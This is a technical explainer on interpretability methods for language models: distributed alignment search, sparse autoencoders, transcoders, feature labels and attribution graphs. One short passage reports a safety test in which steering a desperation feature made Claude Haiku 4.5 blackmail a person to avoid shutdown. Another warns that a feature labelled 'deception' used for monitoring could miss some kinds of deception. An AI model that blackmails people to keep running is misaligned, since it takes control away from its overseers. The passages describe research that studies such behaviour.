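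| Site | Learned direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect the MLP's output. Every direction in the residual stream matters to some later component, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect the name movers' queries. The three residual-stream patches have roughly the same effect. In the MLP, the learned direction's effect depends heavily on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP slightly favours the right name. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of something the MLP learned.

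The same mechanism may explain why ROME could edit facts at layers where causal tracing found little effect. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resembled changes along a single direction, and those changes had almost no effect once Makelov and colleagues removed the disconnected part.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and use the three-neuron example against the test itself. Raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 also leaves the output unchanged, so part of the third neuron's own direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, patching the third neuron from input 5 into input 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the only neuron that carries the signal fails the test.

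Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP direction flipped the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the logit difference by nearly half is a large effect for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. In a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that this tests only a trivial causal model that returns the source's answer, and that a direction should be trained on many examples and tested on different ones.

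The reply shows that removing the disconnected part is not a reliable test by itself, but the reply does not explain away the result with random weights. The two groups largely agree on where the model represents the name position. In the reply's own experiments, DAS reached an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP.

Searching the residual stream at a token position is a sensible precaution because any earlier signal at that position has to pass through it. Researchers can then check which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the S-inhibition heads write to the residual-stream direction, as expected from the circuit researchers found by hand.

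### Maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation is a linear map, meaning that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. Models may store some variables in more complicated ways, which a more flexible map might capture. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map can be arbitrarily flexible, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task.

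Two of the assumptions explain why. Different inputs must always produce different activations, and at every layer, each possible answer must have some activation that leads to it. A flexible enough map can then carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the input from its activation, computing any variable the algorithm needs, and choosing an activation after the swap that gives the predicted answer.

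This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues took a causal model of the Mary and John task with one variable for the order of the names, and fitted it to Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Their non-linear maps had near-perfect IIA even on models with random weights. In the largest model, an eight-layer map fitted almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The IIA of linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely.

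Besides restricting the map to linear functions, another control is to test it on new kinds of input. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, the flexible map's IIA was low. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts that a network may implement many algorithms in a trivial sense, but similarly argues that a good explanation should predict behaviour in new cases. An explanation of the price task, for example, should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira.

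Neither control is conclusive. Requiring a linear map assumes that the model stores the variable linearly, which may be part of what the researcher wants to find out. A linear map can also learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues suspect that this happened when a linear map's IIA exceeded the model's accuracy, as it sometimes did in their experiments. It may also have happened with Alpaca, where the best IIA was 0.90 and the model's accuracy was 0.85, although the Alpaca study suggests instead that some patches put the model in a better state.

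### Joining two unrelated directions

A linear map can also pass the test by linking two unrelated directions in the model. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". With a map that links them, a swap from "man" to "woman" changes "is" to "are", as if the model used gender to choose the verb. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such parasite features with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

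The direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary runs, unlike the silent neuron in the three-neuron network, so searching the residual stream doesn't rule out parasite features. New test sentences may not expose them either, because both directions can work on sentences that weren't used to fit the map. Comparing the variable with the unpatched model's answers would catch the gender example, since that model doesn't write "the woman are", but it would miss a false variable that matched those answers. A researcher would still have to show that the model itself connects the two directions, for instance by finding heads that read the first and write to the second.

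## Learning features and checking what they mean

Unlike distributed alignment search, a sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unlabeled directions, and researchers must work out what each one means. People can find a plausible pattern in almost any list of examples, so each label needs its own test.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

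f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. Each column of W₂ is the direction of one feature. The quantity to minimise is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖ + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

where the first term is the length of the error and the second is a charge for every active feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used λ = 0.1 for Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They kept every direction at length one, since the autoencoder could otherwise lower the charge by shrinking the feature activations and lengthening the directions.

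Take an invented activation of two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that partway through training the encoder gives

f₁ = ReLU(1.2 − 1.6) = 0

f₂ = ReLU(−1.2 + 0.5 × 1.6) = 0

f₃ = ReLU(0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 − 0.2) = 1.8

The decoder returns 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44), which is 0.2 away from x, so the loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.38. Raising f₃ to 2 rebuilds x exactly and lowers the loss to 0.2. Setting f₁ to 1.2 and f₂ to 1.6 would also rebuild x exactly, but the loss would be 0.28, so training favours using f₃ alone.

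Marks and colleagues trained each dictionary for Pythia-70M on about 2 billion tokens, with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. Some features stopped activating during training, so the researchers reset any that had been inactive for 12,500 steps. The trained dictionaries left between 1 and 17% of the variance in the activations unexplained, depending on the site. A newer design, TopK, keeps a fixed number of the largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty.

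### Imitating a layer with a transcoder

A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at one site, but tracing requires knowing how a feature before an MLP affects a feature after it. The effect passes through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a measurement on one prompt may not hold for the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a Polish-surname feature that turns on a later feature. A researcher who patches on one prompt can't tell whether English surnames would do the same, or whether the Polish-surname feature sometimes fires without any effect.

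A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder but a different target. It reads the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output:

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, the direct influence of one feature on a later one at the same token is a simple product, as long as the stream's rescaling factor stays fixed:

contribution = z × (d · e)

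Here z is the earlier feature's activation, d is the direction it writes, and e is the direction the later feature reads. If d · e is 0.5 and z is 3 on some prompt, the earlier feature adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. The 0.5 comes from the weights alone, so only z changes from prompt to prompt. With sparse autoencoders on either side of the original MLP, both factors would change.

The product covers only direct routes. Influence that travels between tokens also depends on the attention weights, which Dunefsky and colleagues take as given without explaining how the model computes them. A transcoder can also match an MLP's output without computing it the way the MLP does.

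Transcoders seem to lose little interpretability or accuracy compared with sparse autoencoders. Dunefsky and colleagues judged 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from a sparse autoencoder, both for a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, without knowing which was which. They found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features. In three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders damaged the model's predictions no more than equally sparse autoencoders did, although the researchers tuned the learning rate only for transcoders.

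They also tried to work out what features mean only from their connections to other features, without reading the text that activates them. One feature in GPT-2 small drew on earlier features for semicolons at the current token, and for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at the tokens before it. They guessed that it fires on semicolons in academic citations. The examples that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

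### Labels and how to score them

Researchers usually label a feature from the text snippets that activate it most strongly. They also look at the tokens it promotes, which they find by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output matrix. For large dictionaries, a language model reads the examples and writes the label.

Another model can then grade the description. In a test called fuzzing, the grader sees texts with some tokens marked and judges, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An older test compares a model's predictions of the feature's activation at every token with the real values, which takes much more computation.

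Human judges find features easier to interpret than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of neurons and features from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6 and randomly chosen features 52.8, while the features with the largest effects on a classifier of biographies averaged 81.5. The judges tended to name a topic, such as politics, and miss grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns.

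All these scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, a researcher has to change it while the model runs and see whether the output changes as the description implies. The researcher can suppress the feature by setting it to zero or a negative multiple of its value, or strengthen it.

### Two features for green

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) gives an example of how a good label can mislead about what a feature does. When a model answers "What is the color of grass?", several features about green are active. They come from a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to more than one layer. Two of them activate most strongly on similar examples, promote mostly words for green, and sit in similar middle layers. Suppressing one changes the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

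The features further downstream explain the difference. The first feature feeds into ones for writing hexadecimal colour codes, such as #6dbe5b. The second feeds into ones for naming colours in several languages, including one that promotes the word "green". If so, the first feature should matter when the question is about codes, and suppressing it does change the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

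Anthropic then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing exactly one of the features changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 had to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature. The score for each ranking is

normalised rank = (rank of the right feature − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

so placing the right feature second out of four scores 1/3. Zero is perfect, and guessing averages 0.5. To find the downstream features, Anthropic weighted the connections between features by how they activate together on real text.

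| What Opus 4.7 saw about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.457 |
| Strongest examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Strongest examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

The scores in the first two rows are barely better than guessing, a poor result for the descriptions researchers rely on most. Downstream features help, but the best score is still far from zero. The sample is small, with only ten groups, and they were chosen because their features look alike. Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments.

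The distinction can matter for safety testing. Anthropic studied several features related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features had downstream connections that suggested acting on desperation rather than discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail the person, while strengthening the others did not.

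### Circuits made of features

Testing features one at a time is slow, so Marks and colleagues combined dictionaries with the gradient methods used for heads and neurons. They rewrite each activation as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error

where each v is a feature's direction and the error is whatever the dictionary misses. Since the right-hand side equals x exactly, the model's output doesn't change, but every feature and every error term becomes a node that a researcher can patch. They run a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", estimate the effect of swapping each node with attribution patching or integrated gradients, and keep the nodes above a threshold. They then do the same for the connections.

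The 2025 version of the study applied this method to verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", both models detect whether the subject is singular or plural and then make matching verbs more likely. A second route carries the subject's number to the end of the clause "that the managers like".

Faithfulness here is the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is set to its average value. In the feature circuits, about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, whereas explaining half of it with neurons took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. This comparison makes the features look more efficient than they are, because each error node counts as one node but holds the whole unexplained part of an activation. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream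 severely damaged the models.

The circuits that people read restored much less. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, and some of their nodes were still unreadable error terms. The faithfulness tests also excluded the first third of each circuit, where components respond to particular words. The diagrams therefore only partly explain even a simple grammatical rule in a small model.

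Later work has also weakened the case against building circuits from neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of features. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, since Marks and colleagues counted any single number in an activation as a neuron, including those in the residual stream.

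The circuits were more useful for removing a bias. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found the features the classifier relied on and read the features' labels. They judged 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those features to zero. The table gives each classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies, where a gender accuracy of 50% means its answers no longer reveal gender.

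| Classifier | Profession, Pythia | Gender, Pythia | Profession, Gemma | Gender, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

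Nobody used balanced data to choose the features, so the choice relied on the labels. A circuit can support a useful edit without explaining everything.

Marks and colleagues also automated the search by grouping text according to how Pythia-70M processes it and computing a circuit for each of thousands of groups. Some circuits showed that what looked like a single behaviour had more than one mechanism. For example, Pythia uses one set of features to predict "to" after words such as "asked" and another to predict it after an object, as in "direct the user to". Marks and colleagues say that evaluating these circuits remains an open problem.

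### Features that split or go silent

A concept represented by one feature in a small dictionary may split into several features in a larger one. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L". This splitting is usually harmless, because a researcher can find both features.

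Absorption is a worse problem. In another of these dictionaries, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate feature for "short" fired instead. Its direction contained only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it supplied a similar amount. Suppressing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, suppressing it no longer had a significant effect.

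The charge for active features causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Representing "short" with both features costs 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature that points halfway between them can represent the word exactly with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the dictionary does better if the general feature stays silent on that word. Chanin and colleagues trained a toy autoencoder in which a general feature was present 25% of the time and a specific one, which never appeared without it, 5% of the time. The average cost is

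Separate features: 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30

With absorption: 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 ≈ 0.27

Their autoencoder learned the solution with the lower training loss, but it recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language model dictionaries they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. This is a concern for anyone who monitors a model with a feature labelled "deception", because the feature could work on every example the researcher checks and still fail to activate on a kind of deception that has its own feature.

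### Dictionaries that differ between training runs

Training a dictionary starts from random weights, and different starting weights produce a different dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in dictionaries trained from different starting weights. TopK dictionaries were less stable than those trained with a penalty on feature activity. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

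The unstable features may matter less than you would expect from their number. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, June 2026) estimated for each feature how likely a similar one is to appear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and responded mostly to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

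Even the unstable features reflect something real about the model. If the activations for a family of rare words lie in a plane, one dictionary may describe the plane with two directions and another with the same two rotated by 45 degrees. The dictionaries share none of these directions, but both pairs span the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a synthetic model. In such cases, a researcher can make claims about the plane but shouldn't attach much meaning to any one direction.

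### Readable features in untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found statistically significant responses using a then-standard analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any method that produces an explanation for a network known to contain no relevant mechanism. In its simplest example, a probe predicts the sentiment of film reviews with better than chance accuracy from a BERT model with random weights.

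Sparse autoencoders can fail in the same way. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write descriptions, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In many settings, the trained and random models scored about the same. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where each token got fresh random numbers every time it appeared. The gap between trained and random models was narrower in larger models than in the smallest one, so a high score may be even weaker evidence at larger scale.

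A random network can have readable features because it still turns the same word into similar activations each time. A feature that fires on "Paris" gets an accurate label and a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about Paris. Heap and colleagues found signs of this when they measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as expected if features become more abstract, while features in randomised models kept responding to one or a few tokens.

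Common tests can also fail to detect randomness in a dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues in which dictionaries whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these tests.

### What baselines and causal tests can rule out

Heap and colleagues' result discredits the average label score as proof, but they do not conclude that dictionaries find nothing in trained models. The result suggests running the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model and counting only the difference. Unlike fuzzing, the spread over tokens passes that test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends several such comparisons, including with models that have only one block of weights randomised and with checkpoints from partway through training. For probes, a formal version of the comparison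 removed some false discoveries and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

Suppression and steering give a stronger defence, because an untrained network has no correct answers to disturb. The relevant control is random features from the same dictionary. In the biography experiment, removing random features changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points, while removing the features people had judged irrelevant raised accuracy on professions by 8 to 27 points, an effect that label scores alone could not have shown.

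However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the comparison with a random network a low bar, and argues that causal tests are also flawed. Incompatible explanations may pass the same interventions because of backup pathways. A null result also doesn't show that a feature is unimportant. Suppressing the first green feature did not change the answer about grass, and suppressing the main "starts with S" feature would have no effect on "short", yet both features matter on other prompts. Predictions about new prompts are less likely to come true by accident, especially when a rival feature with almost the same label would predict something else, as with the hex code for green.

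## Tracing features through a single prompt

Feature tracing is meant to show how a model gets from a prompt to its answer. A feature's label can show what the feature responds to, and a suppression experiment can show whether an answer depends on it, but neither shows how the model reaches that answer. Unlike activation patching, feature tracing doesn't need a corrupted prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that several other groups have since rebuilt. Anthropic researchers developed it on an 18-layer research model, and a companion paper applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model the company released in October 2024.

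### Replacing the MLPs with features

The method starts with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoders described earlier each imitate one MLP, so if several layers in a row strengthen the same concept, each layer's transcoder learns its own copy of the feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. One cross-layer feature can replace all the copies in such a path.

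At layer 3, for example, the calculation is

a₃ = JumpReLU(E₃x₃)

ŷ₃ = D₁₃a₁ + D₂₃a₂ + D₃₃a₃

Here x₃ is the residual stream, E₃ is the matrix that reads features from it, and a₃ is the list of feature activations. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. D₁₃ is the matrix through which layer 1's features write to layer 3, and ŷ₃ is the imitation of the MLP's output. Training is much like that of a single-layer transcoder, but adds up the errors at every layer.

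The replacement model is the original model with these imitations in place of all its MLPs. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later features, so the errors build up. With the 18-layer model's largest dictionary, which has 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was deliberately hard, because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

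The replacement model disagrees with the original so often that it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add error nodes to account for whatever the features miss, as Marks and colleagues did. They also fix the attention weights and the factors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original model's run on that prompt.

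The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Its construction guarantees this, so the agreement is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

### Building the attribution graph

The result of tracing is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the features active at each token, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. As with single-layer transcoders, the strength of the connection from one feature to another is a simple product:

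edge = activation of the source × virtual weight

The virtual weight adds up every direct route from what the source writes to what the target reads. Suppose a feature writes to layers 5, 6 and 7, and these three outputs contribute 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 per unit of activation to the input of a feature at layer 8. The virtual weight is 0.35. If the source has an activation of 4, the edge is 4 × 0.35 = 1.4. When the target is at a later token, the routes pass through attention heads, and the virtual weight includes their frozen attention weights.

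Because everything between features is frozen or linear, the weights of the edges into a feature add up exactly to the input to its JumpReLU. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total of all edges into the same node. With A for the resulting table of edges and I for the identity matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

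B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers one-step paths, A² covers two-step paths, and so on. Suppose 40% of an output's input comes directly from feature P and 60% from feature Q, and half of Q's input comes from P. Then P's total influence on the output is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

By default, they keep the most influential nodes until these account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then keep enough edges to preserve about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. On a prompt about the acronym IASG, different settings gave these results:

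| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph, with pruned nodes counted as errors. A graph small enough to read easily leaves out much of the explanation.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group those that play the same role on this prompt into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues grouped them by hand because no automatic method they tried could handle every case. Grouping is necessary partly because features are often narrower than their labels suggest. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.

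### The graph for an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completes with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word activate features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. The features for D and A also activate a group that promotes "DA", and these paths converge on features that promote "DAG".

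Three features respond to "Digital", each in different spellings or contexts. They form one supernode because only the word's first letter matters here and all three feed the same later features. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the N is already there, and directly raise the score of "DAG". "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model attends, which the graph does not explain.

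To test the graph, they reversed the sign of each supernode's activations in the original model. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "DA" features. But suppressing the feature for A in second place barely changed the score of "DAG", and they had to set it to −5 times its normal value to see an effect. This may be partly because its supernode contains only one feature, while the one for D contains six.

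Some of the agreement is automatic because the researchers hold the attention weights fixed, so the effect of suppressing one feature on the next follows almost directly from the weights that define the edge. A more informative test is whether the effect continues through later features to the answer. For each supernode, the researchers also chose the range of layers where suppression had the largest effect on the answer, which makes the results look stronger.

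### Replacing Texas with California

In the best-known example, from the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model gave "Austin" a probability of 98%. It might have done this through a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, or by first identifying the state as Texas.

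The graph contains both routes to "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features activate Texas features, while "capital" features activate others that promote the names of capitals, and together these raise the score of "Austin". The other is a direct edge from "Dallas" to features that promote "Austin".

If the Texas step matters, replacing it with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues traced a similar prompt about Oakland to find features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, set the Texas features to −2 times their normal value and switched on the California ones. The answer changed to "Sacramento", with a probability of 97%. They repeated this with other places:

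| Features added | Strength | New answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is much stronger evidence than showing that suppressing Texas damages the answer, because the graph predicts which new answer should appear, and damage alone would be unlikely to produce Constantinople. Features for places that aren't American states needed large strengths, which suggests that they fit the mechanism less well. The experiment doesn't measure how much Haiku normally relies on the Texas route compared with the direct one.

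### Rhymes and sums in Haiku

Another case study tested whether Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model's most likely next line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the line's ending to "a powerful habit".

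Lindsey and colleagues also suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green" found in another poem. About 73% of the lines the model then wrote ended in "green". Adding this feature at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because Haiku does not always plan or because the dictionary lacks the right features.

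The results for addition were less consistent. For 36 + 59, Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the answer and another for its last digit. Some features work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model were adding 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91.

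They also mislabelled several of these features at first. One seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" but responded to the two final digits, 6 and 9. They caught the mistake by checking every two-digit sum, an exhaustive check that isn't possible for a feature about, say, refusing requests.

### How reliable the graphs are

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is rough because the researchers judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model does.

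Ameisen and colleagues ran two broader tests on the 18-layer model. In the first, they set each feature in 20 graphs to zero and measured how much later features changed in the original model. The changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

The second test made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The normalised squared error was about 0.4. The effects diverged considerably over further layers, especially in size, and more so with larger dictionaries. The replacement model is therefore least reliable over long chains of features, which are often the most interesting part of a graph.

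Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's answer as the most important check, because they don't depend on interpreting the features correctly. The Texas experiment passes this check, but most edges in a published graph are never tested this way.

### Why attention goes where it does

Because the attention weights are frozen, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but not how the model picked that word to copy. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

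Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions. If features u₁, u₂, … make up the stream at the position doing the attending, and v₁, v₂, … the stream at the position it may attend to, then

score = sum of uᵢᵀWvⱼ over all pairs i and j

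where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score, and further terms cover constants and whatever the features miss. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so that they know which scores to explain.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the attention-score calculations of 3–10% of the heads. Haiku stopped copying "Sally" and instead predicted common names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, heads attend to the option with "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option switched the model's answer to that option.

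The number of possible chains of heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, so the extension by Kamath and colleagues places sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and traces one layer at a time. This gives up an advantage of transcoders, because the edges pass through the original MLPs and an edge measured on one prompt may not hold on another. The scores also don't fully explain the final attention weights, because the softmax normalizes them across all positions.

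Tassis and Crovella (2026) look for low-dimensional signals that make an attention head attend from one token to another. Their method, ACC++, uses a single run of the model and no replacement model.

### Inactive features and error nodes

A graph normally includes only active features, but an answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. Haiku has features that make it more likely to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan, these "can't answer" features are inactive, so they do not appear in the graph. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing this prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This approach again requires a second prompt, and the researcher has to guess which comparison will be useful.

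Error nodes hide other parts of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a scrambled-letter request for password-stealing software, which the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the features behind the refusal came from. The dictionary probably represented these words so badly because it had learned from ordinary text. This is also a problem for safety work, where unusual prompts often matter most.

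### Transcoders that skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also distort the part of the computation that they do reproduce. Because an early feature can write directly to a late layer, it can produce the right output there without the steps in between. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates this with a two-layer network whose weights the researchers set by hand. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1. It checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer computes

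e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

and the second layer computes

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1 and f is 0. If c and d also differ, either g or h is 1, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. If c and d are the same, i = ReLU(1 − 1) = 0. The second layer depends on the results of the first, so this is a two-step computation.

A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features ever became active. Four first-layer features each activated on one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly to the second layer's output. An attribution graph would therefore show several one-step paths from input to answer, although the real network takes two steps and cannot compute the answer without its second-layer neuron.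 A per-layer transcoder learned the correct two steps.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Four separate features, each writing one of these vectors, would have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

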